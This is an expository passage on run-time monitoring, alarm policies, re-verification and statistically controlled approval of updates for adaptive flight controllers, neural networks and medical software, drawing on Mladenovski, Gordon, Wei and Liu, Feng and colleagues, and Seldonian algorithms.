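A pilot cannot study several charts during an emergency, so Bojan Cukic's group at West Virginia University combined four monitors of the Dynamic Cell Structure into a single measure of confidence. *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems* (Mladenovski, 2004) describes two ways to do this. The monitors measure the distance from the latest input to the nearest node, the second-nearest node, the nearest node's neighbours and a set of nodes that are not its neighbours. Dividing each distance by its largest value so far converts it to a degree of doubt between 0 and 1.

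The first method uses Murphy's rule, a formula for combining evidence from sources that may overlap. For two monitors with doubts a and b,

combined doubt = (ab)ⁿ / ((ab)ⁿ + ((1 − a)(1 − b))ⁿ)

and confidence is 1 minus the combined doubt. With n = 1, the formula treats the monitors as independent, so two doubts of 0.9 give a combined doubt of 0.99. Mladenovski used n = 0.5, which leaves the result at 0.9. This is more cautious, because all four monitors observe the same network and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

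The method combines the first two monitors, then adds the third, then the fourth. Later monitors have more influence, so the order matters. Mladenovski proved that sorting the doubts from lowest to highest gives the lowest confidence, and the reverse order gives the highest. For doubts of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the confidence ranges from 0.50 to 0.84 depending on the order. The wide gap shows that the monitors disagree. If all four doubts were 0.9, the confidence would be 0.1 in any order, so a narrow gap is reassuring only when confidence is high.

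The second method uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to several categories. It rates each monitor as good, normal or bad, and 81 rules cover every combination of ratings. The result can be a number or a color, from green for very high confidence to red for very low.

Mladenovski tried both methods on seven simulated failures and two healthy flights. In the healthy flights, confidence stayed high. When the left stabilator lost half its surface, the confidence bounds fell below 0.4, and the network took about 60 frames, or three seconds, to recover. With the right aileron locked at −3 degrees, the bounds fell only to about 0.8 and 0.9 and recovered within half a second. Losing half the right aileron barely affected confidence, although the same kind of damage had caused strong spikes in Liu's stability monitors.

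The scaling may explain some of the weak responses. The distances are usually largest when the network starts learning, so a poor start sets a high maximum and makes later failures look small. Two healthy flights are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The score measures how well the nodes match the latest data, not how dangerous the aircraft's situation is, so it also falls while the network is adapting properly to damage.

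### False alarms from five monitors

Each extra monitor may detect a fault that the others miss, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose five monitors make independent errors, each is wrong in 0.1 per cent of checks, and each runs 20 times a second:

false alarms per second = 5 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.1

If a set of monitors makes 100 checks a second in total, and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, there will be a false alarm about every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. Limiting false alarms to one in ten hours of flight would require each monitor to be wrong only once in 3.6 million checks. Engineers can instead require an abnormal reading to persist, or several monitors to agree, before an alarm is raised.

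| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor, one check | 10 seconds | None |
| Same monitor, two checks in a row | 2.8 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| Same monitor, three checks in a row | 116 days | 0.10 seconds |
| Any two monitors at the same check | 83 minutes | Wait for the second monitor to respond |
| Any three monitors at the same check | 58 days | Wait for the third monitor to respond |

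These figures assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true of a flying aircraft. Suppose a monitor is still wrong in 0.1 per cent of checks, but each wrong reading has a 50 per cent chance of continuing at the next check, as it might during a gust. Requiring three abnormal readings in a row then gives a false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 116 days. Getting back to one false alarm every 2.8 hours requires ten abnormal readings in a row and a delay of 0.45 seconds.

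Long persistence requirements also delay the detection of real faults, especially if the signal flickers. If a monitor detects a fault in 80 per cent of checks, three detections in a row take about 0.24 seconds on average, but ten in a row take about 2.1 seconds. A 2.1-second delay would have been far too long in the F-15 pitch test.

Voting fails when one event affects several monitors. If a tenth of each monitor's false readings come from gusts that disturb all five at once, a false alarm occurs about every eight minutes, whether the rule requires two votes or three. Voting can also suppress a correct warning. When Mladenovski locked the right aileron at +3 degrees, one monitor's reading rose much higher than the other three, and a majority vote might have rejected its warning.

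Engineers therefore have to use operating records to measure how often the alarms occur together. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend testing monitors on artificially altered inputs before deployment, keeping logs to find failures the monitors miss, and recalibrating the monitors at intervals if the system keeps learning.

### Choosing a response

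Acting on an accurate alarm can still do harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a model that scored the work of AI agents and ranked good cases above bad ones about 94 per cent of the time, yet intervening based on its scores could lower the agents' success rate.

The mildest response is to alert a person while the system keeps using the network's output. This suits slow changes, such as a weight that grows over several minutes. A person reacts too slowly to handle a hardover, and people who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. An alert is also of little use if it reports low confidence without showing which signal lowered it.

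Freezing the learning stops further changes to the weights but keeps the current correction. This is sensible when the weights drift while the aircraft is flying well. Freezing too soon after damage leaves the correction unfinished. If the error starts at 8 and learning halves it every second, freezing after one second leaves it at 4, while three more seconds would have reduced it to 0.5. Freezing also keeps any harmful changes the learning has already made.

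Restoring earlier weights removes recent bad learning if the saved copy predates the fault. But a copy from before the aircraft was damaged lacks the correction the aircraft now needs. A sudden change of weights can also jolt the aircraft, and if a faulty sensor caused the trouble, the network will learn the same mistake again unless learning also stops. For a language model, going back to the previous release is easier, but it may bring back a fault that the update had fixed.

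Switching to a fallback controller removes all of the network's influence. This protects best against a bad network, but it is also the most harmful response to a false alarm on a damaged aircraft. In Bosworth's flights with a canard multiplier of −1.5, disengaging the network would have removed more than half of the margin against a fall in loop gain. With a frozen stabilator, disengaging the original network might have helped, because it tended to worsen handling.

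The choice depends on the probability q that the network is really at fault once the alarm has sounded. Disengaging it is worthwhile if

q × harm avoided > (1 − q) × benefit lost

Suppose that a bad network would do 10 units of harm. On a healthy aircraft, where losing a good network would do 1 unit of harm, disengaging it is worthwhile if q, the probability that the network is bad, exceeds about 9 per cent. On a damaged aircraft, where losing a good network would do 40 units of harm, q has to exceed 80 per cent. Engineers can only estimate these values, but the calculation shows why one threshold does not suit both situations.

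A staged response limits the harm from a wrong decision. A monitor can freeze learning at the first sign of trouble and switch to the fallback only if the trouble continues, as the floating limiter did on the F-15. It can also require stronger evidence before intervening once other sensors have confirmed damage, much as NASA loosened the limiter's window after a simulated failure.

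## Checking after every adaptation step: cost, delay and exposure

Engineers can examine the updated network itself instead of waiting for an alarm, for example by running it on stored test cases or by proving that its output stays within a limit. They can do this before an update takes effect, just after, or only at intervals. Frequent checks limit how long a bad update can do harm, but they take more computing time and can slow learning.

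### The arithmetic of checking

The F-15's second network could change its weights 80 times a second. If a check took 0.05 seconds, checking every update would need 80 × 0.05 = 4 seconds of processor time for each second of flight, which is impossible on one processor. Four processors could keep up if each checked every fourth update, but each result would still arrive four updates late.

If the system checks only every 40th update, a check starts every half-second:

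share of processor time = check time / interval = 0.05 / 0.5 = 10 per cent

longest exposure = interval + check time = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 seconds

Exposure is longest when learning goes wrong just after a check has copied the weights. The next check starts half a second later and takes another 0.05 seconds to produce a result. A fault that starts at a random moment goes unchecked for about 0.3 seconds on average.

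| Check every | Share of one processor | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 updates | 100% | 0.10 seconds |
| 8 updates | 50% | 0.15 seconds |
| 40 updates | 10% | 0.55 seconds |
| 400 updates | 1% | 5.05 seconds |

A check that takes half a second is too slow for a hardover. The faulty pitch command in the earlier example would reach 550 before the check finished, whereas the floating limiter held it at about 52. A weight that grows over several minutes hardly changes in half a second, so an occasional check of the whole network can handle slow faults like this, with a simple limit on the output to handle fast ones.

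Checking each update before it takes effect removes the exposure but slows learning. If every update has to wait 0.05 seconds for approval, the network can make at most 20 updates a second instead of 80. A correction that would have taken 2 seconds to learn takes about 8. Engineers could compensate by raising the learning gain, but that risks overshoot.

### Learning on a separate copy

Another option is to let a copy of the network learn while the version in use stays fixed. The copy replaces the version in use only after it passes a release check. Developers of language models usually work this way, retraining and testing a new version while users continue with the old one. Waiting several days may do little harm for them. On a damaged aircraft, even the half-second between releases in the example above delays help, and a more thorough check would delay it further.

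In a control loop, the separation can also disrupt learning. Suppose an aircraft needs a correction of 10, and each update adds 5 per cent of the current error. A network connected to the controls reaches about 8.7 after 40 updates, because the error shrinks as the network learns. A disconnected copy has no effect on the aircraft, so the error stays at 10 and the copy adds 0.5 at every update, reaching 20 after 40 updates. Once the system releases the copy to the controls, the error becomes −10 and stays there for the next 40 updates, which take the copy back to zero. The correction then swings between 0 and 20 indefinitely.

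Halving the gain would stop the swings in this example only because the numbers happen to match. Engineers could instead use a model of the aircraft to predict its response to the copy's correction, but damage to the aircraft may make that model wrong. A classifier needs no such model, because the copy can produce its own answer for every input, and that answer can be checked against the label.

Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, describe a separate-copy scheme for the US Navy, which wants to track aircraft on the decks of ships. Each of several small image classifiers has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set replaces the reserved one only under these conditions:

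- A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights fail those standards, or the new ones perform better and the operators have chosen to maximise performance.

A monitor also tests the system on a stored test set to check whether it has forgotten earlier tasks. Live images have no labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy on them and relies on several measures of confidence instead. It can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

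The team tested the scheme on rotated handwritten digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees was right every time at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 per cent of the time at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining made no significant difference in the trial with quickly changing images, but it kept the system accurate well beyond its original range in the trial with slowly changing ones, as expected if delayed learning helps only when conditions change slowly. However, the rotation rose by 10 degrees per step in the "quick" trial and by 5 to 20 degrees in the "slow" one, and each result averages only three runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of speed.

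### Gordon's adaptive agents

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon worked out how software could re-verify an agent after every learning step. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. That law is too general to test, so Gordon's agents must satisfy specific properties, such as never deleting a user's file.

Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states, each representing a subtask, and transitions that specify which actions lead from one state to another. In Gordon's main example, a lander and two rovers explore a planet. One rover collects samples and passes them to the other, which delivers them to the lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. Gordon studied two kinds of property:

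- An invariance property forbids something at all times. For example, the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting.
- A response property requires one event to follow another. For example, if the first rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive.

A model checker is a program that tests a property by searching every combined state the agents can reach. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 combined states, and with 12 possible joint actions the transition table has more than a million entries. If the property fails, the model checker gives a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates the property.

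The agents follow a cycle:

1. Before deployment, the model checker verifies the plans.
2. During use, an agent changes one part of its plan to suit new conditions.
3. The model checker verifies the changed plan.
4. If a property fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

Gordon proved that the third step is unnecessary after some changes. Deleting a transition, or narrowing the conditions for it, can only remove possible sequences of actions. If every sequence in the old plan satisfied the property, every remaining sequence does too. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete its "transmit" action without a new check. But too many deletions could leave a plan that does nothing, and an empty plan satisfies every property, so the learner has to check separately that the plan is still useful.

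Adding a transition or widening its conditions can introduce forbidden behaviour, so these changes need a check. Within a single plan, moving an action to another transition that already leaves the same state preserves every invariance property, because it makes no new state or action reachable. This move can still break a response property. Suppose action *a* leads to a state from which action *d* eventually follows. If learning moves *a* to a transition that loops back to its starting state, the agent can repeat *a* forever and never reach *d*.

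When several agents learn separately, redirecting an action is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Widening a condition in one agent's plan can allow a combined transition that did not exist before. Only deletions and narrowing conditions remain safe without a check.

### Faster re-verification

When a change does need a check, Gordon's faster methods verify only the part of the plan that the change could affect. They start searching from the states where the change occurred, skip any that the agents could never reach, and at first follow only the changed action. The table gives average times over 30 runs with three 45-state plans, on a workstation that is very slow by present standards.

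| Change | Property | Full check | Faster check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transition redirected | Invariance | 0.40 seconds | Under 0.002 seconds |
| One transition redirected | Response | 0.77 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| One transition widened, general method | Response | 2,871 seconds | 2,424 seconds |
| One transition widened, special test | Response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

If these agents learned 80 times a second, the faster invariance check would fit easily between two updates. The full check would span 32 updates, and the faster response check would span about seven.

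The paper's best-known result, a speed-up of about half a billion times, comes from the last row. It applies only when an agent widens a transition in a single plan, and the special test often rejects safe changes. These false rejections made up half of its results on the 45-state plans and a third on the 25-state plans. The full check also did more work, because it searched for every violation and found more than 12,500 on average, whereas the special test only accepts or rejects the change. For the same kind of change, the general method reduced checking time by about 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

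Gordon argues that the false errors matter little, because an agent could test many alternative changes in the time a full check takes to verify one. That is reasonable if another change would work equally well, but the speed does not help if the agent needs the particular change that the test wrongly rejected.

The guarantees have other limits. A response property has no deadline, so a plan could pass even if the lander took a week to receive the samples. The method also assumes that agents make one change at a time and that their plans involve no probabilities.

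Gordon left repair to future work. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) tests a limited form of repair on a simulated controller that manages stock. When a diagnostic test fails, the system can add a rule, delete one or change the rules' priority. It then tries the repaired controller on new simulations, which provide evidence that the repair works but do not prove it. One edit fixed the unstable orders that followed the removal of a smoothing rule. No single edit could fix failures caused by a lack of resources, and the system rejected some partial repairs because they broke other limits.

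Gordon later took the name Diana Spears and discussed this work in an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*. Spears had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real problems and had come to favour run-time checking. After a talk by Spears in about 2000, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center took up the subject, but they checked stability and performance against reference models at run time instead of verifying logical properties. Spears considered this approach promising, called self-repair the most important open problem, and recommended keeping monitors and shut-off mechanisms separate from the system's own controls and disconnected from the internet.

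### What does not carry over to neural networks

Gordon's fastest methods depend on a change affecting only one small part of a plan, so that the check can skip the rest. An ordinary learning step in a neural network can change every weight at once, and each weight may influence the output for many inputs, in which case the check can't skip any part.

The proof about deletion does not apply to neural networks either, because deleting a weight can create new behaviour, whereas deleting a transition removes it. Suppose a network's output is 2x₁ − 2x₂ and both inputs are always equal, so the output is always zero. Without the second weight, inputs of 1 give an output of 2. The closest equivalent to Gordon's safe deletion is a tighter limit on the output, which can only remove possible outputs. This guarantees that the output stays within the limit, but not that the aircraft stays stable, because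 the tighter limit may block a correction the aircraft needs.

A model checker can also list every state of a finite plan, but a network's inputs usually vary continuously, so verifying it means covering whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Reusing an earlier proof

The usual method starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, give an example in which the input lies between −5 and 3 and the output must lie between −2 and 12. A single calculation gives an output range of 0 to 13, which exceeds the upper limit. But the calculation overestimates the true range, so the network may still be safe. Splitting the input range at −1 gives output ranges of 2 to 10 and 0 to 5. Both are within the limits, which proves that the network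 meets the requirement.

Large problems can need a great many such splits. In Wei and Liu's experiments, repeated splitting and the calculations it required took up to 99.4 per cent of the time. They want to verify the network at every time step before anything uses its output, and to stop the system if verification fails. To make this fast enough, they reuse earlier work in three ways:

- They keep the splits from the previous check instead of searching for new ones.
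- They calculate how far the weights can move before the earlier result might fail, and skip the check while the weights stay within that margin.
- They reuse the ranges for layers that have not changed. If only the last layer learns, the calculations for all the earlier layers still hold.

Together with similar methods for changing inputs, this made verification up to 100 times faster. A check that originally took one second would then take 0.01 seconds, just short enough to fit between two updates of the F-15's network. But a 100-fold speedup is the best case, and a system that must verify every step has to meet its deadline even in the worst case.

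*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same idea to the cases in a proof. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so a verifier can split a difficult problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Repeated splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when every case at the end of a branch passes. For a slightly changed network, the verifier starts from a modified version of the old tree. If the old proof ended in eight cases, a new search that made the same splits would have to examine the original problem, six intermediate cases and the final eight, or 15 in total. With the old tree, the verifier can go straight to the final eight. It also uses the record of which splits helped last time.

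The method applies to networks with the same architecture, so it would suit retraining that changes only the weights, but not a network such as the Dynamic Cell Structure after it has added a node.

Reusing earlier verification results may save little time, even when the reuse is logically sound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that stores combinations of on and off units it has already ruled out, then reuses them for later questions about the same network. The largest speed-up was 1.9 times, even though the weights never changed. The paper also reports that savings from incremental methods depend strongly on the problem. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a small update will be quick to verify.

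### Preparing proofs in advance

Engineers can avoid this deadline by finishing the slow calculations before the system goes into use. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, do this for models of the environment. Each time they modify a model, they also modify the proof that the controller is safe under it. They recommend doing most of this at design time because it takes a lot of computation. During use, the system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model and discards any model that its observations contradict.

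Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes could slow it at 4, 6 or 8 metres per second squared, so that it would need 50, 33 or 25 metres to stop. The car keeps a gap of at least 50 metres until its measurements rule out the weakest brakes. The proof is useful only if one of the prepared models is accurate, so it would not cover damage that reduced braking below 4 metres per second squared. It also applies to the environment and the controller, not to the weights of a network.

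In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a lower and an upper limit for each weight and prove in advance that the network meets a requirement for every combination of weights within those limits. Any learning method can then propose an update. If the update would take a weight outside its limits, the system sets that weight to the nearest limit.

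For example, suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the inputs are 1 and 0.5, and the output must be at least 1. Engineers allow w₁ to vary from 0.8 to 1.2 and w₂ from 0.6 to 1.4. The lowest possible output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so every allowed pair of weights is safe. If an update would change the weights to 0.5 and 0.7, the output would fall to 0.85. The system instead sets the first weight to 0.8, its minimum, and the output is 1.15.

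This correction takes only two comparisons per weight, so it can run after every update without delaying learning much. NASA's limits on the F-15 weights worked the same way, but without a proof that every combination of weights within them was safe.

### What the certified regions cover

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues chose accuracy on an earlier task as the property to preserve. They estimate it from a sample, so the guarantee needs a statistical margin:

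margin = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

Here β is the permitted probability that the guarantee is wrong, and N is the number of samples. With β at 0.05, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.2 for 10,000. A guarantee of 90 per cent accuracy from 1,000 samples therefore requires the worst network in the region to score about 94 per cent on them. The calculation is valid only if engineers chose the region without using those samples.

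The only network whose weights could all change was small. It had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns and had fewer than 2,000 weights between them, followed by one ordinary layer. It learned handwritten digits two at a time. In the tests on colour photographs and text, a large pre-trained model stayed fixed and only a small classifier on top of it learned. One test trained this classifier to detect hate speech in one dataset and then adapted it to five others. The guaranteed accuracy on the first dataset was often substantial, but the guarantee did not cover changes to the language model.

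Training on two digit tasks took an average of 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for an earlier method that also restricts weights to safe ranges. Calculating the region, which is done once, took 13 seconds. That is slightly under half of the 27 seconds added to ordinary training, although the paper attributes most of the extra time to it. The rest came mainly from training within the limits. An aircraft that learned 80 times a second would make more than 1,000 updates in 13 seconds, so engineers would have to calculate the region before flight.

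Large networks are difficult because uncertainty builds up from layer to layer. In a chain of layers with one positive weight each, if every weight can vary by 10 per cent either way, the output after three layers can range from 0.73 to 1.33 times its original value. After 30 layers, it can range from 0.04 to 17 times. In practice, the calculated range is also an overestimate. To keep the guarantee, the method may have to restrict the early layers so tightly that they can hardly learn.

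A region can also be safe but useless for the next task. In one digit experiment, a network confined to its region reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second task. Using a little data from that task to decide which weights could move raised the best average to 73 per cent. A hospital that plans to extend a diagnostic system to a known disease could supply such data, but engineers cannot supply it for unforeseen aircraft damage. If the necessary correction lies outside the region, the system would stay within its proven limits but might fail to recover.

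Learning several tasks in turn makes the restriction tighter. The method calculates a region for each task and allows only weights that lie in every region. The overlap between the regions can shrink until no useful update remains. Keeping some old data helps, because the method can then calculate a single region for all the tasks.

### How small approved steps add up

A check that compares each version only with the one before it can approve a large change in small steps. Suppose an update passes if it lowers accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. Twenty updates in a row could pass while accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent.

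Release checks therefore need a fixed reference, just as the floating limiter needed a fixed range limit. If accuracy may never fall more than 2 points below the original 95 per cent, a fifth half-point loss fails the check.

Wei and Liu's margin applies to how far the weights have moved since the last full calculation, not since the last update. With a margin of 0.05 and updates of 0.02 in the same direction, the third update triggers a new calculation. None would if the margin applied to each update separately. Engineers can similarly use the weights' distance from a fixed copy to decide when to run a full check, since measuring that distance takes little computation.

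After a successful calculation, Wei and Liu take the new weights as the reference for the next margin. This is safe because each full calculation tests the output against the requirement, not against the previous version. The same distinction applies to certified regions. Suppose engineers calculate a new region after each round of learning and allow accuracy to fall 2 points below its latest value. Accuracy could then fall 10 points over five rounds, even though every region came with a valid proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum accuracy for each task and keeping it as the network learns new tasks.

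A fixed requirement, such as 95 per cent accuracy on stored examples, is usually better than a rule that the network must resemble its original version. A network controlling a damaged aircraft may need weights far from the original ones, which a resemblance rule would block. But a network can keep meeting the fixed requirement while its answers to other inputs get worse with every update. A check based on a sample will also sometimes pass a bad update by chance, and the probability that this happens at least once grows with the number of updates.

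Even a good requirement can go out of date. NASA could loosen the floating limiter in advance for the failures it planned to simulate. For failures nobody has planned for, someone has to decide whether to relax the requirement, and the learning network should not be able to make that decision.

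## Testing many updates in a row: how small mistakes accumulate

Most release checks use a sample of test cases, because engineers can formally verify only small networks or simple properties. Each approval therefore carries some risk, and a system that keeps learning needs many approvals.

### A hundred tests

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of harmful updates, and developers propose 100 harmful updates that are independent of one another. Then

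chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 per cent

Suppose a test gives each harmful update an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer proposes 100 updates and all of them are harmful, five will pass on average. Most developers propose a smaller share of harmful updates. But even if only one proposal in ten is harmful, the chance that at least one harmful update passes is about 40 per cent after 100 proposals.

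The 5 per cent error rate usually applies to updates that are only just bad enough to count as harmful. The test detects much worse updates more reliably, so a typical mistake does little harm by itself.

Small losses can also pass without any mistake. No test of finite size can prove that two versions are equally good, so many checks accept an update if it is unlikely to be worse by more than a set margin:

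measured change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the measured change, and the factor 1.645 sets the rate of wrong passes at 5 per cent. With a margin of 5 percentage points and a standard error of 1 point, an update passes if its measured loss is less than about 3.4 points. An update that really loses 2.5 points passes about 80 per cent of the time, as designed, because its loss is within the margin. Three such updates in a row lose 7.5 points in total.

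### Reusing the test set

The 99.4 per cent figure assumes that the test's mistakes are independent, which requires fresh test cases for each update. Labelled cases are expensive, so developers often reuse them.

Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, on the same 1,000 cases. Each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will score about 92.4 per cent on average, but only about 90 per cent on new cases. Versions of one network share many of their errors, so the real gap is usually smaller, but it tends to grow with the number of versions tried. Keeping the changes that raised the score and dropping the rest is enough to cause this, even if nobody trains on the test cases.

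Reusing a test set also repeats its errors with each update. If the 1,000 cases happen to include nobody with a certain rare disease, the test will never show that an update has made the network worse at detecting that disease.

Two methods from 2015 limit how much developers can learn from a test set. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares results on the training and test data. It reports the test result, with random noise added, only when the two differ noticeably.

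Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that such methods cannot evaluate an update that uses a new kind of measurement, because the stored cases lack it. They test each update on data collected after its developers proposed it, so the developers cannot fit the update to the test data, but collecting the data can take a long time. In one of their examples, a blood test for early signs of cancer, the right answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. The blood test result may also change what doctors and patients do, so the right answer may never be clear.

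### The bio-creep study

In drug research, "bio-creep" means that drugs can gradually get worse when each new one only has to be almost as good as the last. Feng and colleagues studied whether the same could happen to medical software. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a protocol agreed in advance, but it did not specify how to judge each update.

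The simulated software decides whether a patient has a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 points and at least one improves. Feng and colleagues compared six approval rules:

- **Never update:** keep the first version.
- **Approve everything:** release every proposal.
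- **First version:** the update must be acceptable compared with the original.
- **Latest version:** the update must be acceptable compared with the one in use.
- **Error budget:** the update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and the tests share a limited allowance for mistakes.
- **Refillable budget:** the same comparisons apply, but proven improvements add to the allowance.

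The table gives the average sensitivity over 50 runs of three simulations. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Rule | Slow decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
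| Error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Refillable budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A manufacturer might propose changes like these to make its software simpler or cheaper. The latest-version rule approved almost nine updates per run, and both measures ended about 7 points lower. The first-version rule prevented most of this decline because it compared the accumulated losses with a fixed reference.

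The second simulation showed the weakness of that rule. The proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better, ten rounds at a time. The first version detected only 70 per cent of sick patients, so a version that detected 75 per cent still passed easily after the software had reached 80 per cent. The first-version rule approved 42 updates per run, and the software lost much of its earlier improvement.

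A fixed reference is therefore not enough for a network that improves. The standard has to rise with each real improvement without falling after each small loss. Comparing an update with every version approved so far achieves this, and both budget rules did well in both simulations. However, the budget rules also used stricter tests than the simple rules, and no simulation varied the choice of reference and the strictness of the tests separately. In the slow decline, the first-version rule did about as well with ordinary 5 per cent tests, which suggests that the choice of reference mattered more there than the budget.

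### Error budgets

An error budget limits the expected number of mistakes over a series of tests. If a₁ is the probability that the first test wrongly passes a bad update, a₂ the probability for the second, and so on, the rule requires

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ budget

The chance of passing at least one bad update is no greater than the sum of the individual tests' error rates, even if the tests are not independent. Feng and colleagues limit this sum to 0.2 for any window of 15 rounds. If 15 tests share that limit equally, each can have at most a 1.3 per cent chance of passing a bad update.

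When a test leaves the window, its share becomes available again, so the budget limits how often mistakes happen but not their total number. Over 100 rounds, it allows up to about 1.3 bad approvals on average. A single budget for all time would leave almost nothing for later tests, a problem that also arises when one deployed model is checked repeatedly. Feng and colleagues accept that no automatic rule of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full review by experts every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

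Comparing an update with every earlier version does not require a larger error budget. The procedure starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failed comparison. A bad update can pass only if the test wrongly accepts it at the first version for which it is not an acceptable replacement, so the probability that it passes is no greater than the probability of that one mistake.

The refillable budget allows more mistakes when the software is clearly improving:

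expected bad approvals ≤ 0.2 × (1 + expected number of proven improvements)

With four proven improvements in a window, it allows one bad approval on average. An improvement counts only if the new version is better than the last one that counted. If every approval counted, a manufacturer could raise the number of bad approvals allowed by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

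Stricter tests need more data. If a test must detect a certain improvement 80 per cent of the time, cutting its rate of wrong passes from 5 to 1.3 per cent takes about 1.5 times as many cases. Dividing a total rate of 5 per cent equally among 100 tests leaves 0.05 per cent for each, and each test then needs about 2.8 times as many cases as it would at 5 per cent.

The third simulation, in which the manufacturer kept retraining the software on a growing set of data, shows the drawback of the budget rules. Every rule that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95 or 96 per cent, but the budget rules took longer to reach it. Averaged over the run, the software missed about ten more of every hundred sick patients under the budget rules than when every update was approved. This comparison favours approving everything because most of the proposed updates were improvements. In another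 simulation, every proposed update was 4 points better than the version in use. Average sensitivity was 79.0 per cent with every update approved, 77.1 per cent under the latest-version rule and 75.3 per cent under the error budget.

Changing conditions are a more serious problem than delay. Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose performance rose and fell in cycles, timed so that an update that was worse on average looked better for a while. The error-budget rule approved some of these updates, and its average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for never updating. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on these rules. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), is about finding approval rules that still control errors when the data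 change. Until engineers have such rules, the guarantees are weakest when conditions change, which is also when continued learning is most useful.

### Seldonian safety tests

Philip Thomas and colleagues built a release test into the learning algorithm itself. They described the approach in *Science* in 2019 and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

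1. The user defines unacceptable behaviour as a measurable quantity g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a permitted probability of error, δ.
2. The algorithm splits the data in two and uses the first part to choose a candidate policy, which is a rule for making decisions.
3. It uses the second part for a safety test, which calculates an upper bound on g that is correct with probability 1 − δ.
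4. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the system keeps its old policy.

Suppose a diagnostic program may miss no more than 5 per cent of sick patients, so g is the miss rate minus 5 per cent. The candidate misses 70 of the 2,000 sick patients in the second part of the data, or 3.5 per cent. With δ at 0.05, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.2 per cent, so the candidate passes. If it had missed 7 of 200, the rate would be the same, but the bound would be about 5.6 per cent. The old policy would then stay because 200 patients are too few to show that the candidate is safe, though it may well be.

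The probability δ applies to one run of the test. If developers adjust a rejected candidate and try again on the same data, the chance of at least one test error grows, and the candidates start to fit the test data. Keeping the old policy is safe only while that policy still works, and it may not work on a damaged aircraft.

### Models retrained on live use

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* reported in 2022 that developers had generally updated clinical prediction models once, when a need arose, rather than on a regular schedule. By contrast, some software companies now release new versions several times a day.

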